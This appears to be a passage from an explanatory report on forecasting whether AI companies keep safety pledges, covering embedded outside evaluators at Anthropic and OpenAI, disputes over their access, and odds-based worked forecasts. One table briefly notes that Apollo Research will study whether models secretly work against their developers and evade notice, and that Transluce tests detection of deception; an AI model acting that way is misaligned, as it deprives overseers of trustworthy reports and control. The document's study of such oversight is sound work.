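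Staff who care about safety can still lose an argument with their employer. OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, say it did so because they put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests (Roose and Newton, 2026, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*). That is one side of a dispute, but OpenAI's superalignment team also had committed leaders and still ran short of computing power.

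The best-supported reason to discount a pledge less is that the company controls the work. Five companies finished their safety frameworks in the last days before the Seoul deadline because they didn't need anyone else's help to publish a document. A new legal duty justifies a small adjustment if the law covers the promise itself, but none if the company can leave the promise out of its legal documents.

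### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are people from an outside organisation who work inside an AI company and can see some of its internal systems. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company admit them, partly to check whether it was keeping its own commitments. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in which he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks and said Anthropic was committing to admit them without waiting for other companies.

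Anthropic acted about a month later, giving six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It kept the right to require some redactions. Anthropic says it chose this approach because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of that material would help attackers or competitors.

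OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. The details below come from OpenAI's text, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and from two of the evaluators, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

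| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
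| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

This is less than Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

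The disagreement grew in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the access OpenAI had initially planned to give, and that the two sides were still negotiating. According to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), Nightingale's researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

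Altman's promise had no date, but it can be tested, and so far OpenAI seems to have narrowed it. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but he says it does not meet Altman's promise. He finds it plausible that the programme meets a different pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI could still keep Altman's promise, because it and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

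Gyges argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic because it is too small, some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic could end their arrangement at any time. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that both companies negotiated for control over what evaluators could publish. But METR probably has some independence, since it has published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October, and NPR says the findings led some people to call for new regulation.

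The main limitation for a forecaster is that most of these evaluators study how models behave, not whether a company met a dated goal. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. It seems reasonable to raise the estimated chance that a pledge will be kept slightly if an evaluator will examine it. Evaluators may also reveal that a company delivered less than it announced, which would make the record look worse even as companies' behaviour improved.

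### A forecasting procedure

1. *Write the pledge as a checkable question.* It should state who must do what, by when, and which evidence will settle it. If a forecasting platform already has a question on the pledge, check whether its rules count late or partial delivery as success.
2. *Choose the closest cohort.* A similar task usually matters more than a similar industry. A promise to publish something belongs with the Seoul frameworks, whoever makes it.
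3. *Start from that cohort's rate.* For a small group, add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as in the Seoul calculation, so that a short run of luck doesn't produce an extreme forecast.
4. *Adjust for control, cost to revenue, outside checking and clarity.* Adjust only where the pledge differs from the cohort, because the starting rate already includes whatever they have in common.
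5. *Split the forecast* into kept on time, kept late, narrowed and dropped.
6. *Update when the wording changes*, and keep scoring the original promise.

The adjustments are easiest to make in odds, the number of successes expected for each failure. A probability of 75% is odds of 3, because success is three times as likely as failure. Each adjustment multiplies the odds by a factor. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 1.5 is a modest advantage and 0.5 is a serious problem. The final probability is the final odds divided by the odds plus one. Adding percentage points would be simpler, but a few favourable adjustments could push the forecast above 100%.

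The multipliers in the next two examples are judgements, because the record of AI pledges is far too small to measure them. A sensible person could choose different ones.

### A policy proposal due on 15 December

Anthropic set a goal of publishing a policy proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026. On 5 December, the question would be: "Will Anthropic have published a proposal by 15 December on how governments can support embedded evaluators, covering how they are funded, what access they need and how to protect their independence?" All three subjects come from the Roadmap, so a document that skips one of them would count as narrowed.

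The closest comparison group is the Roadmap's own goals. Anthropic met five of seven in full by the first date. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives six of nine, or 67%, which is odds of 2 to 1.

- *Control:* × 1.5. Anthropic controlled the work on its other goals too, but writing a proposal is easier than building a security system.
- *Cost to revenue:* × 1. Hardly any of the earlier goals threatened revenue, so this one is no different.
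- *Outside checking:* × 1.5. Anyone can read a published proposal, whereas most of the earlier goals ended in work that outsiders couldn't see.
- *Clarity:* × 1. Naming three subjects makes the goal easier to check, but also gives Anthropic three ways to fall short.

The odds become 2 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%. Most of the remaining 18% should go to Anthropic narrowing the goal or meeting it late. It could publish something with little about funding, decide that Amodei's essay of 30 November already meets the goal, or publish a few days late. Anthropic is unlikely to drop the goal with so little time left.

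### A pause that depends on rivals

The second pledge is invented so that it can have a date, but it resembles the pacing commitments that AI companies discussed in 2026. On 1 January 2027, a leading AI company promises that by 31 December 2027 it will have gone six months without training any model above a stated size, provided its four main rivals do the same.

The question should be whether the company completes the pause by that date, whatever its rivals do. If they refuse and the company therefore doesn't pause, it has broken no promise and would deserve little blame. The pledge would still count as dropped, as Google's cookie pledge did, because there would be no pause for anyone to rely on.

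Promises to pause are the closest comparison group. The Future of Life Institute graded five companies with safety frameworks and found that four had weakened or voided their promises. The fifth, xAI, has never had to act on such a promise, so counting it as a success is generous. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure changes the rate from one in five to two in seven, which is 29%, or odds of 0.4.

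- *Control:* × 0.5. The earlier promises needed only the company's own decision, but this one needs four rivals to agree.
- *Cost to revenue:* × 0.5. The starting rate covers promises that survived on paper, and a real six-month pause would be far more expensive. The multiplier would be lower still if rivals were free to carry on.
- *Outside checking:* × 1.5. Embedded evaluators could see whether large training runs had stopped.
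- *Clarity:* × 1. A stated length and model size are clearer than most old thresholds, but they also make it harder to claim that a smaller step was enough.

The odds fall to 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.15, which is a probability of 13%. If the pause fails, the most likely reason is that at least one rival refuses. A narrower pause is also quite likely, such as one that lasts a few weeks or covers releases but not training, because OpenAI and Anthropic both did something similar in 2026.

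| Outcome | Policy proposal | Conditional pause |
|---|---|---|
| Kept on time | 82% | 13% |
| Kept late | 7% | 5% |
| Narrowed | 9% | 27% |
| Dropped | 2% | 55% |

The last three rows are rougher than the first, because they depend on a guess about how each pledge would fail. The first row also changes a good deal when the judgements do:

| Change to the method | Policy proposal on time | Conditional pause on time |
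|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 13% |
| Make no adjustments | 67% | 29% |
| Apply every adjustment twice | 91% | 5% |
| Start from the original Seoul signatories | 74% | 32% |

The estimated chance of being kept stays between 67% and 91% for the proposal and between 5% and 32% for the pause. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that the proposal is much more likely to be kept than the pause, but should not give much weight to the difference between 82% and 74%.

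Scoring past forecasts would show whether the adjustments help. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. If Anthropic publishes the full proposal on time, the 82% forecast scores (1 − 0.82)², or 0.03, and the unadjusted 67% scores 0.11. If it doesn't, they score 0.67 and 0.45. The adjustments worsen the score more when they are wrong than they improve it when they are right, and it would take dozens of pledges to show how often they are right. Until then, the opinions of people in the industry are a useful check, as Forrester's survey of marketers was for Google's cookie plan.

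### When the wording changes

A company often changes the wording of a pledge before it breaks it, so a forecaster should watch for such changes before the deadline. For example, Altman offered evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but in November OpenAI offered them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

Suppose a forecaster had given the September promise a 60% chance of being kept, or odds of 1.5. Suppose also that companies are four times as likely to soften their wording before falling short as before delivering in full, a ratio guessed here for illustration. The softer wording in November would then divide the odds by four, to 0.375, which is a 27% chance. Apollo's complaint in December should lower the forecast again, but by less, because it concerned the same narrow access that the November wording had already suggested.

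A change to a pledge can also raise the forecast, as it should if OpenAI named a date and listed the systems that evaluators could use. A postponement reduces the chance of on-time delivery to zero, but it doesn't show that the company has given up. After Microsoft delayed the end of basic authentication, a forecaster should have moved most of that probability to "kept late", whereas Google's decision to replace the removal of cookies with a prompt was a reason to move it to "narrowed" and "dropped".

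### Plans that need several companies

Some safety plans work only if every leading company takes part. If five companies each have a 60% chance of keeping a pledge, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five keep it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. To raise that to 50%, each company would need about an 87% chance of keeping the pledge.

Companies share governments, investors and news, so their results usually aren't independent. If good and bad political conditions are equally likely, and each company has a 90% chance of keeping the pledge in good conditions and a 30% chance in bad ones, the average is still 60%.

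| | All five keep the pledge | None of them does |
|---|---|---|
| Independent companies | 8% | 1% |
| Companies that share the same conditions | 30% | 8% |

Shared causes therefore make it much more likely that all five companies will keep the pledge, but also that none will. That helps a plan that needs all five, but hurts a plan that needs only one, such as a promise to share a safety tool that everyone could then use.

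Pledges that depend on one another are worse than independent ones. If five companies would each have had an independent 60% chance of acting, but each will now act only if the other four do, the chance that all five act is still 8%. The other 92% of the time nobody acts, whereas at least one company almost certainly would have if the pledges were independent. A conditional pledge protects the company that makes it from falling behind, but the public loses the partial success it would probably have had.

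In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues write that voluntary measures may be less likely to succeed when they require coordinated action, because they are less likely to move markets and reorganise supply chains. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" seem to have reached a similar view, since they asked the US government for help rather than asking their employers for another promise.

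### Using a pledge that may slip

How much to rely on a pledge depends on what happens if it isn't kept. An 82% chance of getting Anthropic's proposal is enough for a legislator's adviser to set aside a day in late December to read it, but not enough to schedule a hearing that would be pointless without it. Anyone planning security work should assume that AI development will continue, and treat the conditional pause as extra time if it happens.

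A missed pledge can still be useful, because the company may have to explain itself. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks only because it had to explain a postponed goal. In its October update on that goal, Anthropic added that it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Critics would also have had a much weaker standard for judging OpenAI's programme if Altman had never said "employee-like".

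Better wording would make these pledges more informative. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to a particular company or part of the industry. They also recommend that companies show what they changed because of the pledge, which requires a record of what the companies were doing before it.

Altman could have promised this instead: "By 1 March 2027, six people chosen by METR will be able to read the same code, training records and internal messages as a member of our safety team. They may publish a list of every request we refuse. We will announce any change to these terms 30 days before it takes effect." Transluce's agreement with OpenAI already contains a version of the second sentence, since it lets Transluce report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

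OpenAI might be less likely to keep the specific pledge in full than the vague one, because there are more ways to fall short of it. But outsiders would know by 1 March whether the evaluators had the promised access, and if they didn't, the list of refused requests would show what was missing.
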